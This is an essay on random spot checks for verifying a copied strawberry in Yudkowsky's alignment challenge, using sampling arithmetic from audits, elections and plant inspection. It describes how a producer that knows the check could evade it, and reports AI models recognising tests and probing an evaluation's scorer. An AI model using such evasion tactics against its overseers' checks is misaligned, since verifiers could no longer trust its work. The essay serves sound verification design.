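# Random spot checks of a manufactured object whose producer expects them

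## Judging a copied object from a few of its cells

In a spot check, someone examines part of an object, or part of a batch of records, to draw a conclusion about the whole. Auditors check invoices this way, nuclear inspectors check containers of material, and election officials check paper ballots. The arithmetic is simple if the faults are unrelated to the check. It is harder if a capable producer knows about the check in advance and may have put its alterations where it expects nobody to look.

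The producer makes the object, and the verifier checks it. The verifier does not trust the producer, which may be a person, a company or an AI system. The object discussed below is a strawberry.

### The strawberry challenge

The strawberry example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long argued that advanced AI will be very hard to control. In an early, modest version, Yudkowsky (2016) asked in *Goal-concept identification* how to convey to an AI a request like "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either".

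Two years later the request had become much harder. In a conversation with the podcast host Sam Harris, published in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Yudkowsky said that one task contains almost all of the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to do what its makers intend): "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level." He picked it because an AI would have to invent its own biotechnology to do it, while the result is clearly physically possible. The task also raises no deep moral question. He worried that a system trying to make it as certain as possible that the strawberries reach a plate might build further superintelligences, prevent people from shutting it down, or put up giant fortresses around the fruit.

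In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, explains what each part of the challenge tests. The AI must place the two strawberries on a plate "and then do nothing else". Copying a strawberry at the level of cells requires the AI to be capable. If it produces a strawberry rather than something else, that shows people can direct it. If it then stops, that suggests it is corrigible, meaning roughly that it stays within limits and lets people correct it or shut it down. Soares adds that stopping could instead mean the AI is very well aligned with a delicate human idea of inaction.

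All of this assumes that someone can tell whether the copying happened. Two ordinary strawberries can look alike, so an outsider who wants to confirm the copying has to examine cells. This is a far narrower problem than alignment, because a verifier could confirm every cell of the copy and still know nothing about what else the producer did while making it. People in other fields have worked on this problem for decades, and much of what they learned applies here.

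The simplest arrangement has an ordinary strawberry as the original and a second one that the producer delivers as its copy. The original supplies the specification. An altered cell is a cell of the copy that differs from its specification by more than a stated tolerance, whether through error or through intent. (People dispute what "identical at the cellular level" should even mean, and the verifier has to settle that before anything else.)

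### About two million cells

Horticulturists have counted the cells in a strawberry. Cheng and Breen (1992), in *Cell count and size in relation to fruit size among strawberry cultivars*, grew three cultivars in a greenhouse and followed the fruit through its development. For mature fruit they reported these averages:

| Cultivar | Fruit weight | Receptacle cells |
|---|---|---|
| Tillikum | 3.8 g | 0.72 million |
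| Tristar | 11.5 g | 1.96 million |
| Selva | 15.6 g | 2.94 million |

The receptacle is the fleshy part that people eat. The count excludes the small "seeds" on its surface, called achenes, which are separate structures. The middle cultivar, with 1.96 million cells, is a convenient running example.

Strawberry cells are also big. Cheng and Breen put their mean volume in ripe fruit at about 6 million cubic micrometres, the volume of a cube a bit under a fifth of a millimetre on each side. Their size makes a good deal of difference to the resources needed to examine them.

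Examining every cell takes a long time, even in a small piece of tissue. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most thorough such examinations so far. The researchers cut a block of mouse brain measuring 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, with people working in shifts around the clock in case the machine had to stop. Five automated electron microscopes then ran for about six months. This produced 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of raw data and a reconstruction of more than 200,000 cells.

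The data and microscope time needed to image a strawberry depend on its volume. At roughly the density of water, a fruit of 11.5 g fills about 11,500 cubic millimetres, or some 12,400 blocks of the size that Bae and colleagues imaged. Imaging all of it would produce about 25 exabytes (25,000 petabytes) and take more than 6,000 years on the same five microscopes. The strawberry has only about ten times as many cells as the block, so scaling by cell count would give about 20 petabytes and five years. That estimate is far too low because a strawberry cell is much larger than a brain cell. A single strawberry cell would take up all five microscopes for a little over a day and produce about 13 terabytes.

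Other starting points give the same order of magnitude. Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, needed 1.4 petabytes for a cubic millimetre of human brain. At that rate, the strawberry would need about 16 exabytes. *On human nanoscale synaptome* also scales up by simple multiplication, from 2 petabytes for a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex to 1 exabyte for 500 cubic millimetres, which would put the strawberry at 23 exabytes.

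It is fair to object that these figures assume imaging at about 4 nanometres, which neuroscientists use to see the connections between neurons, and a strawberry has no neurons. Coarser imaging takes far fewer resources. *Synchrotron Radiation‐Based Tomography of an Entire Mouse Brain with Sub‐Micron Voxels* describes X-ray imaging of a whole mouse brain with volume elements 0.65 micrometres on a side, which produced a dataset measured in terabytes. At that resolution, the strawberry comes to about 42 trillion volume elements, or some tens of terabytes, which is manageable. A verifier could perhaps scan the entire fruit this way, and it would be worth doing, since the scan might well reveal a missing or badly misshapen cell. But it would reveal very little about structures smaller than a micrometre, and a producer that knew about the scan would keep its alterations below that size. Imaging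 detailed enough to find such alterations remains practical only for a few cells.

Electron microscopy of this kind also destroys the cells, because the tissue must first be chemically fixed and cut with a very sharp knife. Even counting cells can destroy the whole fruit. In *Developmental changes in cellular components of fruit size in strawberry*, Cheng and Breen (1991) digested the receptacle with the enzymes pectinase and cellulase, then counted the loose cells in a chamber. A verifier who examined every cell at this level of detail would have a complete report but would have destroyed the strawberry.

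### Twenty cells out of a hundred

The verifier examines some cells and uses them to judge the rest. In a toy example, a strawberry has 100 cells, 10 of which are altered, and the verifier examines 20 chosen at random. Suppose for now that the test is perfect, so it flags every altered cell examined and no others. The verifier rejects the fruit if any of the 20 is altered.

The altered fraction is the number of altered cells divided by the number of cells in the object, here 10/100, or 10%.

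The evasion probability is the chance that an object altered to this extent passes. For that to happen, all 20 picks must land on unaltered cells. The first pick does so with probability 90/100. If it does, 89 unaltered cells remain among 99, so the second does so with probability 89/99, and so on down to 71/81 for the twentieth. Multiplied together:

90/100 × 89/99 × … × 71/81 ≈ 0.095

The detection probability is the chance that the check finds at least one altered cell, which equals one minus the evasion probability. For a verifier who looks at a fifth of this fruit, it is about 90.5%.

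Both figures depend on how many cells are altered. If only one of the 100 cells is altered, the verifier finds it only if it is among the 20 sampled, so the detection probability drops to 20%. Random sampling usually finds widespread alteration but often misses rare alteration, and a bigger sample reduces those misses only slowly.

The 9.5% is the chance that a fruit with ten altered cells passes, not the chance that a fruit that passed has ten altered cells. The latter also depends on how likely the producer was to alter ten cells, which the check does not measure.

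### Accidents and a producer that knows the check

In the toy example, the verifier picked cells at random. Many real inspectors choose what to check less carefully, which often works well enough when defects are accidental.

Suppose the 100 cells are arranged in ten rows of ten, and the verifier always examines the top two rows. If a faulty process spoils ten cells at random, the chance that all ten fall outside those rows is again 9.5%, because the calculation is the same whether the randomness comes from the verifier or the accident. Accidental damage can also be clustered. If a blocked nozzle spoils one whole row, and each row is equally likely to be hit, the verifier misses it 80% of the time. That is a bad check, but each miss is still bad luck, since where the verifier planned to look had no effect on which row was spoiled.

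If a producer alters the ten cells on purpose and knows that the verifier will check the top two rows, it can put all ten in the other eight rows. The evasion probability is then 100%, even though the number of altered cells and the size of the sample are the same as before. The verifier's calculations no longer apply because they assumed scattered faults, and the verifier can't tell this from the results, which show no faults.

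The verifier can remedy this by supplying the randomness. If the draw (the random event that decides which cells to examine) gives every set of 20 cells the same chance, then any ten altered cells have a 9.5% chance of all escaping examination, whether they sit in one row, in a ring around the stem or anywhere else. This holds only if the producer cannot foresee the draw and cannot alter the fruit afterwards. A producer that learns the 20 locations in time can restore those cells to specification or put the alterations elsewhere, which returns the evasion probability to 100%.

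A skilful producer can therefore try other methods. It can alter fewer cells, since sampling often misses rare alterations. It can alter cells in ways the test does not detect. Or it can tamper with the list from which the verifier draws, so that some cells can never be selected.

AI models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and this can affect their behaviour, according to a September 2025 report by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* recounts that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI models became focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to get information about it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged in August that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked. OpenAI has since said that each generation of models is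 better at detecting tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), although in one comparison six models did worse in the test than in real use, so noticing a test does not always make the result look better. None of this evidence is about manufactured objects, and it does not show that an AI system asked for a strawberry would cheat, but it is a reason not to design a check that works only if the producer ignores it.

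### The verifier's steps

Against such a producer the order of the work matters almost as much as the work itself.

1. The verifier defines the cells, the reference that each one must match, and the tolerance beyond which a cell counts as altered. Left until after the examination, this step turns every odd-looking cell into an argument.
2. The verifier decides what altered fraction the check must catch and with what detection probability, and calculates from these how many cells to examine. If a handful of altered cells could do serious harm, a random sample of ordinary size will probably miss them, and the verifier needs a further method aimed at those cells.
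3. The verifier draws up the sampling list, the complete list of cells or locations that the draw can select, and settles the random procedure that will select from it.
4. The producer commits to the finished object, in a way that would expose any later change. Only then does the draw take place.
5. The verifier examines the selected cells, with a test whose sensitivity (the chance that it flags a cell that is in fact altered) is known from trials on cells altered on purpose.
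6. If no examined cell is altered, the verifier states what the pass supports: the altered fraction that the check would have caught, the probability of catching it, and the kinds of alteration that the test could detect.

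## Defining the cells, the reference and what counts as altered

If the verifier leaves the cells, the reference or the tolerance vague, the producer can use that vagueness to hide an alteration, and checking a larger sample later does not fix this.

### Cells and the spaces between them

The obvious unit is the cell, but the 1.96 million cells in the running example are those of the receptacle alone. If the verifier uses that count, the check excludes the achenes and the green cap. The verifier may accept this, but then a pass supports no conclusion about those parts. Neighbouring plant cells also share material where their walls meet. A simple rule is to treat a shared wall as part of both cells, so that a fault in it counts against both.

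A bigger gap is that a list of cells leaves out anything that isn't a cell. If the producer makes every cell correctly and then puts a grain of plastic in an air space between three of them, the altered fraction is still zero. A verifier who examined all 1.96 million cells and nothing else would pass the fruit.

The verifier must also sample volumes to cover the gaps. The fruit can be divided into about 1.4 million cubes 0.2 mm on a side, each slightly larger than an average cell. The verifier picks some of these cubes at random and accounts for everything inside, including air and fluid. A cube fails if it contains something that the corresponding cube of the original does not.

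Volumes alone would be awkward, because the cubes cut cells into pieces and a large cell reaches into more cubes than a small one. If the verifier picked random points and examined whichever cell lay at each point, a cell of twice the volume would have twice the chance of selection, and a producer that knew this would alter the smallest cells. The verifier can avoid this by assigning each cell to the one cube that holds its centre, and examining a cell in full when its cube comes up. Every cell then has the same chance, whatever its size. (Cells in the same cube come up together, so the calculations must allow for clusters.)

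A single grain sits in only one or two of the 1.4 million cubes, so a random sample of cubes will almost certainly miss it. Sampling cubes finds foreign material only if there is a lot of it. An X-ray scan of the whole fruit is better for finding a single grain, provided the grain is larger than about a micrometre and shows up against the tissue.

### Who makes the sampling list

Suppose the producer supplies a list of 1.95 million cells that omits the 10,000 it altered. Every cell on the list is correct, so the verifier will find no alterations even if it checks them all, although about 0.5% of the fruit's cells are altered.

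Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones and has to sample from a source that includes them. To look for unrecorded sales, for instance, the auditor samples shipping documents. Cryptographic methods have the same limit. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) built a protocol that lets outsiders confirm that a sample from a private dataset was random. They note that it cannot show that the owner left nothing out of the dataset.

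Election officials have probably done the most to ensure that the list they sample from is complete. To check a machine count, they draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand. They draw from a ballot manifest, which lists the containers and the number of ballots in each, so a ballot missing from the manifest can never be drawn. Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, therefore want a separate "compliance audit" of the paper itself. Officials count the physical paper to check, for example, that the ballots sent to a polling place equal those cast, spoiled and left over, and that no place returns more ballots than the number of voters who signed in. The manifest must also be made independently of the voting system, or "we are trusting the voting system to check itself". This guards against mistakes as well as fraud, since staff sometimes scan a box twice or forget one,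 and a manifest taken from the scanner would repeat the error. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), each county keeps an independent manifest and confirms that the number of vote records in the machine equals the number of ballot cards on the manifest.

The verifier of a strawberry should also build the list of cells from the fruit itself. If an X-ray scan of the whole fruit shows the cell walls clearly enough, software can mark every cell and record its coordinates, and the verifier doesn't need the producer's list.

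If the scan gives only a rough count, a method from elections may help. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) estimates that making the manifest, which normally means counting every ballot, takes 95% to 99% of total audit time in large US states at moderate margins. To avoid that full count, officials first get a rough but trusted count of each batch, for instance by weighing it. They compare this with the voting machine's count, which is precise but untrusted, and reject any gross mismatch. Then they draw some batches at random, favoring larger ones, and count those exactly. In the paper's model of California with a 3% margin, this made an audit that compares ballots with machine records about 438 times faster.

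For the strawberry, the verifier could divide the producer's list into 2,000 blocks of about 1,000 cells each, compare each block with a rough count, and count every cell in 100 randomly chosen blocks. That would expose omissions spread across the fruit, but it would probably miss 50 cells left off the list in a single block, because the verifier has only a 5% chance of counting that block. The verifier has to add the chance of missing such omissions to the evasion probability.

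Weighing the fruit would be a poor way to get the rough cell count. Multiplying 1.96 million cells by their mean volume of 6 million cubic micrometres gives about 11,800 cubic millimetres, slightly more than the volume of the whole fruit. These averages are therefore too crude for detecting tens of thousands of missing cells.

The opposite fault is an entry for a cell that doesn't exist. In *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, Bañuelos and Stark (2012) proved that election auditors can handle an inaccurate manifest by assuming the worst about any selected ballot that nobody can find. The auditors need only an upper limit on the true number of ballots. If the manifest lists 22,371 ballots and there might be 24,000, they draw numbers from 1 to 24,000 and count any number above 22,371 as the most damaging ballot possible.

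This rule is much harsher for a strawberry than for an election. Election auditors who draw a missing ballot examine more ballots, but a zero-failure plan accepts the fruit only if no examined cell is found altered, so a single missing cell leads to rejection. With 1.95 million cells on the list, an upper limit of 2 million and 100 draws, an honest copy would fail 92% of the time. If the limit is only 200 cells above the list, that falls to about 1%. The verifier can therefore use the rule only after getting the count very nearly right. The verifier can also ask why a cell is missing, as the PCAOB has auditors do with missing documents, since the reason may suggest fraud.

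### The original strawberry

A producer that can alter the original can alter the specification. For example, if the producer cannot reproduce a certain layer in the cell walls, it could leave the layer out of the copy and strip it from the original too. The two fruits would then match, and a comparison would find no altered cells.

The verifier has to record the original before the producer handles it, and note when the record was made. The cells of living fruit change as it ripens, so an accurate copy of a strawberry as it was on Monday may not match the same strawberry on Friday.

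An X-ray scan can record the number, positions and sizes of the cells in the whole original. Recording everything at the finest detail would take thousands of years, according to the earlier estimate. Recording just a few cells at that detail in advance destroys them, and the producer will see from the holes which cells the verifier has detailed records of. The producer can then copy the rest of the tissue carelessly.

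It is better for the verifier to keep the original and let the producer study it under supervision, with instruments that leave it unchanged. After the producer hands over the finished copy and the draw takes place, the verifier examines the same locations in both fruits.

Comparing the copy with the intact original may be impossible, because the producer might need to slice up the original to learn how to copy it. The verifier should then control the microscope and keep the slices. Otherwise the reference will be the producer's own account of a fruit that no longer exists. Under a similar rule in Colorado, if staff duplicated a ballot card before the machine counted it, auditors compare the original card with the machine's record.

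The verifier's own examination also destroys cells, in both the original and the copy. The verifier can therefore compare each pair of cells in detail only once, and if the producer disputes the result, neither cell will be intact for a second examination. The verifier should keep the images and any leftover slices. Both fruits should also be prepared in the same way, because chemical fixing and cutting distort tissue, and inconsistent preparation would add differences between them.

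In Yudkowsky's version of the task, the AI makes both strawberries, so there is no independent original. Comparing the two can show only whether they match, so it would not reveal a fault present in both. The verifier would need another test to establish that they are strawberries.

### Pairing a copied cell with an original one

To compare two cells, the verifier has to know which original cell the copied one is meant to match. Similarly, Stark explains in *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* that audits comparing single ballots have required a link between each ballot card and its machine record, which many voting systems cannot provide.

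Strawberry cells have no serial numbers, so the link has to be position. The verifier chooses an axis from stem to tip and a mark on the surface, lines up the two scans, and pairs each copied cell with the nearest original one. A single alignment of the whole fruit may not be accurate enough. If the fruit were a sphere it would have a radius of about 14 mm, so a copy that is 1% too large would put its surface cells 0.14 mm out of place, about three-quarters of a cell's width. The verifier can correct for this by aligning small regions one at a time, using landmarks such as the achenes and checking that each cell has the right neighbours. (Whether the copy may be 1% too large at all is a question for the tolerance.)

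Matching cells by position is better than numbering them in order. If the copy lacked cell 500, numbering would give every later cell the wrong partner, whereas matching by position would leave one original cell unpaired and hardly disturb the rest.

The pairing must be one to one. If two copied cells can share a partner, the producer can leave out a third cell without anyone noticing. Fuller and colleagues found this problem in audits where officials pick a physical ballot first and then look up its record by the number printed on it. If several ballots carry the same number, other records may have no ballot behind them, and officials can never reach those records by drawing ballots. They propose looking for repeated numbers in the sample, but the sample size needed grows with the square root of the number of ballots. Checking for duplicates is easier with a strawberry because, once scans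 of both fruits are on a computer, software can check the whole pairing without anyone touching another cell.

Sampling from the original's list can reveal cells that the copy lacks, while sampling from the copy can reveal extra cells. A complete one-to-one pairing of the two reveals both. Any unpaired cell counts as a fault. The verifier should settle the pairing before examining any cell closely, so that nobody can make an odd-looking cell pass by pairing it with a closer match.

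### How much difference makes a cell altered

Some critics of the strawberry challenge reasonably object that "identical on the cellular level" isn't a scientifically grounded notion. No two cells contain the same molecules in the same places, and a living cell changes from minute to minute. Yudkowsky's wording, "cellular (but not molecular)", doesn't settle every case either. DNA is a molecule, so it's unclear whether a changed gene is a cellular difference or a molecular one.

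The reply is that the verifier does not need biology to supply a definition. A written list of measurable properties, each with a permitted range, is enough to decide whether a given cell passes. Engineers do this for machine parts, which are never exactly identical either. Such a list might look like this, with ranges invented for illustration:

| Property | Permitted difference from the paired cell |
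|---|---|
| Position of the centre, after alignment | 20 micrometres |
| Cell type | none |
| Volume | 8% |
| Nuclear DNA | 5% in amount, none in sequence at chosen sites |
| Wall structure | same layers, 10% in thickness |

A cell that falls outside any of these ranges is altered. The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it changes the meaning of "identical" to "within these ranges on these properties". The producer is then free to vary anything the list omits, such as the sugar content. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that people can be content with their intuitive sense of a strawberry "so long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool it". Here the producer may be trying to fool the verifier, so the verifier has to choose the properties with that in mind and allow for differences that its instruments cannot detect.

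Volume shows how hard it is to set a range. Suppose an honest producer's cells miss their target volume by random amounts that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, and the verifier examines 100 cells under a zero-failure plan:

| Permitted volume difference | Honest cells outside it | Chance that an honest copy fails | Extra material allowed in an average cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62% | almost 100% | a cube 39 micrometres wide |
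| 4% | 4.6% | 99% | a cube 62 micrometres wide |
| 6% | 0.27% | 24% | a cube 71 micrometres wide |
| 8% | 0.006% | 0.6% | a cube 78 micrometres wide |
| 20% | almost none | almost 0% | a cube 106 micrometres wide |

A 1% tolerance makes the check useless because it rejects every honest copy, while a 20% tolerance lets the producer add a lump more than half as wide as the cell. Only about one honest cell in 370 falls outside a 6% tolerance, but nearly a quarter of honest copies still fail, because one such cell among the hundred is enough to reject a copy. If the verifier measured five independent properties with ranges that strict, about three-quarters of honest copies would fail.

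With a range of 8%, a producer with good control could make every cell 7.9% too large without any of them counting as altered, and the fruit would contain almost a gram of extra material. The verifier can prevent this by also limiting the average difference across the sample. Honest errors mostly cancel out, so the average over 100 cells should stay within about 0.6%, and a shift of 7.9% would be obvious.

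The producer is the party best placed to know the 2% figure, but it also gains from overstating it, because a larger figure justifies a wider range. The verifier can measure its own instruments' error by scanning the same fruit twice, but it cannot measure an honest producer's error without an honest copy. It is safer to set the range below the smallest difference that would matter to whoever wants the strawberry. If the producer then says that nobody can work that precisely, it may be telling the truth, but it has not shown that it can do the task.

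## How many cells to examine

Once an altered cell is defined, the verifier can calculate how many cells to examine. The calculations below assume that every cell on the sampling list is equally likely to be selected and that the test never makes a mistake. A test that misses some altered cells requires a larger sample, so these numbers are minimums.

### The chance that an altered fruit passes

Let N be the number of cells in the fruit, m the number of altered cells and n the number that the verifier examines. Mathematicians write C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n cells from N, and the draw gives each of those ways the same chance. The fruit passes only if all n cells come from the N − m unaltered ones, which can happen in C(N − m, n) ways. So:

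evasion probability = C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

For the toy fruit, with N = 100, m = 10 and n = 20, this formula gives the same 9.5% as before, because it is a shorter way of writing the earlier chain of fractions.

If n is a small part of N, taking out the cells already examined hardly changes what remains. Each pick then lands on an unaltered cell with a probability very close to 1 − p, where p = m/N is the altered fraction, and the formula becomes:

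evasion probability ≈ (1 − p)^n

This estimate is always a little too high, because every unaltered cell that the verifier removes leaves a larger share of altered ones behind. For the toy fruit it gives 12% instead of 9.5%, because the verifier examines a fifth of the cells. When the verifier examines a few hundred cells out of 1.96 million, the error is negligible and on the cautious side.

Now let β be the highest evasion probability that the verifier will permit. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to β and taking logarithms gives the sample size for a zero-failure plan:

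n = ln(β) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

If 1% of the cells are altered and the permitted evasion probability is 5%, the minimum sample size is −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07, so the verifier examines 299 cells.

| Altered fraction to catch | Permitted evasion probability | Cells to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 1% | 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

Border inspectors who check plant shipments for pests use the same formula. The International Plant Protection Convention sets their standards, and the tables in its *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) contain all three numbers.

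Cutting the evasion probability from 5% to 1% requires examining only about 50% more cells, but detecting an altered fraction one-tenth as large requires examining ten times as many.

### The rule of three

The sample size can be estimated without a calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so a 5% evasion probability requires about 3/p cells, or 300 for p = 1%. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006), a note for election auditors, explains why this works. The sample should be big enough to contain three bad items on average, in which case it will contain none only about 5% of the time. For a 1% evasion probability the average has to be 4.6, which Rivest rounds up to a "Rule of Five" because it is easier to remember.

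The rule does not depend on the number of cells in the fruit. Rivest compares this to sampling well-mixed sand in which a fixed share of the grains are black. A handful will almost certainly contain a black grain, whether it comes from a cup, a bucket or a beach.

The size of the whole matters when the sample is a large share of it. EPPO's *Sampling of consignments for visual phytosanitary inspection* (2006), a standard from the European and Mediterranean plant health organisation, gives exact sample sizes for detecting a 1% infestation with 95% probability. An inspector must examine 95 units out of 100, 258 out of 1,000, 294 out of 10,000 and 298 out of 200,000. For a strawberry of 1.96 million cells the number is 299, and it stays at 299 for any larger fruit.

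"Examine 2% of everything" is therefore a poor rule, although people often adopt something like it. EPPO gives the example of trucks in which 10% of the boxes contain an infested item. On a truck with 100 boxes, an inspector who opens 2% opens two boxes and has a 19% chance of finding the infestation. On a truck with 3,000 boxes, the same inspector opens 60 and has a 99.8% chance, although 29 boxes would have been enough for a 95% chance.

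### A fixed number of altered cells

All of this assumes that m grows with N. But a producer that wants to avoid detection has no reason to alter a fixed share of the cells. It will alter only as many as its purpose requires, and that number may be the same in a large fruit as in a small one.

To handle a fixed m, it helps to turn the problem around. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, point out that the evasion probability stays the same if m and n change places. From an altered cell's point of view, so to speak, the verifier's sample covers a share n/N of the fruit, and the cell escapes with probability 1 − n/N. All m of them escape with a probability of at most (1 − n/N)^m. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives:

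n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/m))

Aslam and colleagues proved that a sample of this size, rounded up, is always big enough. They also recommend a slightly tighter version that replaces N with N − (m − 1)/2. In their tests on sets of up to 10,000 objects, this version never gave a sample size more than one object larger than necessary.

The table below shows the results of the simple formula for the strawberry, allowing a 5% chance of evasion. The last column shows how long the five electron microscopes from the mouse-brain project would take at their finest detail.

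| Altered cells in the fruit | Cells to examine | Share of the fruit | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,600 (1%) | 300 | 0.015% | 1 year |
| 1,960 (0.1%) | 2,994 | 0.15% | 9 years |
| 100 | about 58,000 | 3% | 180 years |
| 10 | about 507,000 | 26% | 1,600 years |
| 3 | about 1.24 million | 63% | 3,900 years |
| 1 | about 1.86 million | 95% | 5,900 years |

(The table has 300 and 2,994 where the earlier formula gave 299 and 2,995, because both are approximations that can come out slightly high.)

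Unless the sample is a large part of the fruit, the verifier must examine about 3N/m cells. This number doubles if the alteration to be detected is half as large, and doubles again if the object has twice as many cells. Detecting a 1% alteration takes 299 cells in each of the three strawberry cultivars from earlier, which have 0.72, 1.96 and 2.94 million cells. Detecting an alteration of 100 cells takes about 21,000, 58,000 and 87,000 cells, respectively.

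Because m and n can be swapped, a verifier who can examine only 100 cells will catch an alteration of about 58,000 cells 95% of the time.

With a single altered cell, the detection probability is the share of the fruit that the verifier examines. Similarly, *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) describes a contest with nine precincts, where a miscount in just one could have changed the result. Auditors who checked eight of them at random would still miss the bad one a ninth of the time, so 99% confidence would have required checking all nine. A verifier who fears one bad cell in two million needs another method, because random sampling would be of little help.

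Someone also has to choose m, which election auditors can derive from the margin of victory. In an example from Aslam and colleagues, a candidate wins by 1% in a county with 400 precincts of equal size. They assume that a cheat would not dare to move more than 20% of the votes in any one precinct. Each moved vote is lost by one candidate and gained by the other, so the gap changes by up to 40% of that precinct's votes. A false 1% win would then need at least 10 bad precincts, and auditors who check 103 precincts have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one.

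Nuclear inspectors have a physical quantity to work from. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency sets its samples to catch at least one defective item if there are enough of them to add up to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for a bomb. (The agency's formula is an approximation too. Krieger and Burr found that an exact calculation would save at most three samples.)

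Nobody has an equivalent figure for strawberries. The verifier has to work out the smallest number of altered cells that would defeat the purpose of the copy, and that number may be small enough to make spot checks difficult.

The same arithmetic appears in a proposal for checking AI training. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a customer who pays a cloud company to train a model but cannot see whether it did the work as agreed. Their system divides the training into blocks that protected hardware can recompute one at a time. If the company has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10 at random, the chance of catching it is about 65%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the company's best strategy is to concentrate its tampering in as few blocks as possible. If changing one block is enough for its purpose, the same check has a 1%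 chance of catching it.

### Honest copies that fail

Under a zero-failure plan, a verifier can reject many copies from an honest producer. Suppose 0.1% of the producer's cells come out altered by accident. If the verifier examines 299 cells, a copy of the fruit passes with probability 0.999^299, or about 74%, so the verifier rejects about 26% of copies. If it examines 2,995 cells, it rejects about 95%.

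In the first case, the verifier set out to catch a rate of 1% but also rejects a quarter of the fruit with a rate of only 0.1%. In the second case, it presumably wants to reject fruit at 0.1%, since it chose a sample size meant to catch that rate.

To catch a bad fruit 95% of the time, the sample must contain three altered cells on average. For an honest fruit to pass 95% of the time, its sample must contain only about 0.05 altered cells on average. The honest producer's altered fraction must therefore be about 58 times lower than the one the verifier wants to catch, whatever the sample size. The 299-cell plan allows about 340 accidental alterations in the whole fruit, while the plan that catches 100 altered cells allows only one. An honest fruit with two altered cells out of 1.96 million would fail the stricter check about 6% of the time.

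The verifier can be more lenient by allowing a small number of altered cells in the sample. Inspectors call the permitted number the acceptance number. If it is one, the fruit passes when the sample contains no altered cells or exactly one, so the evasion probability has two terms:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

The verifier has to examine more cells to bring this sum down to 5%. For catching a 1% alteration:

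| Altered cells allowed in the sample | Cells to examine | Rejects a fruit with 0.1% altered | Rejects a fruit with 0.5% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% | 68% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% | 61% |

All three plans reject a fruit with 1% altered cells 95% of the time. Allowing two altered cells takes about twice as much work and nearly removes the problem for the honest producer, but it also helps a cheat that stays below 1%. A producer that alters 0.5% of the cells passes 22% of the time under the zero-failure plan and 39% of the time under the plan that allows two.

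Acceptance numbers also make no sense for small m. If the verifier allows one altered cell in the sample, a producer that alters a single cell can never fail, even if the verifier examines the entire fruit.

IPPC notes that many national authorities set the acceptance number at zero for quarantine pests, the ones they most want to keep out. A verifier who distrusts the producer has a similar reason to set it at zero, at least for alterations that could hardly be accidental. One compromise is to set separate acceptance numbers for different kinds of alteration. For example, the verifier might excuse two cells with a volume slightly out of range but reject the fruit for one cell with a changed gene. The verifier has to write these rules down before the examination, or the producer will argue that every altered cell is the excusable kind.

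### Examining in stages

An acceptance number above zero makes it possible to save work by examining cells in stages. The verifier could use this plan:

1. Examine 350 cells. Accept the fruit if none is altered, and reject it if two or more are.
2. If exactly one is altered, examine another 164 cells. Accept the fruit if none of those is altered, and reject it otherwise.

A fruit with 1% altered cells has just under a 5% chance of passing this two-stage check. An honest fruit with 0.1% altered cells fails about 9% of the time, roughly as often as when the verifier examines 473 cells at once and allows one altered. But the verifier examines only about 390 of the honest fruit's cells on average, because it can skip the second stage three times out of four. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022) contains tables of such two-stage plans for auditors and factory inspectors,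 and recommends them where inspection is expensive and some delay does no harm. That describes this case well, since each cell takes a set of microscopes about a day.

Sampling in stages helps a zero-failure plan much less, because a single altered cell is enough to fail the fruit. The verifier can examine cells one at a time and stop at the first altered one, but it must examine all 299 if the fruit is unaltered.

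The verifier must fix the rules for stopping before it sees any results, because extending the check after a failure makes it weaker. Suppose the verifier plans to examine 299 cells and allow no altered ones, but finds one. It then switches to a second valid plan, which is to examine 473 cells and allow one altered. It examines 174 more, finds nothing wrong and passes the fruit. Used alone, each plan would pass a fruit with 1% altered cells 5% of the time. A verifier that switches plans passes such a fruit 5% of the time because the first 299 cells are clean, and another 2.6% of the time because those cells include only one altered cell and the next 174 include none, for a total of 7.6%. If the verifier is also willing to go on to 628 cells and allow two, the total is 9.3%.

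The staged plan avoids this because its first stage is larger than 299. Those additional 51 cells pay for the second chance.

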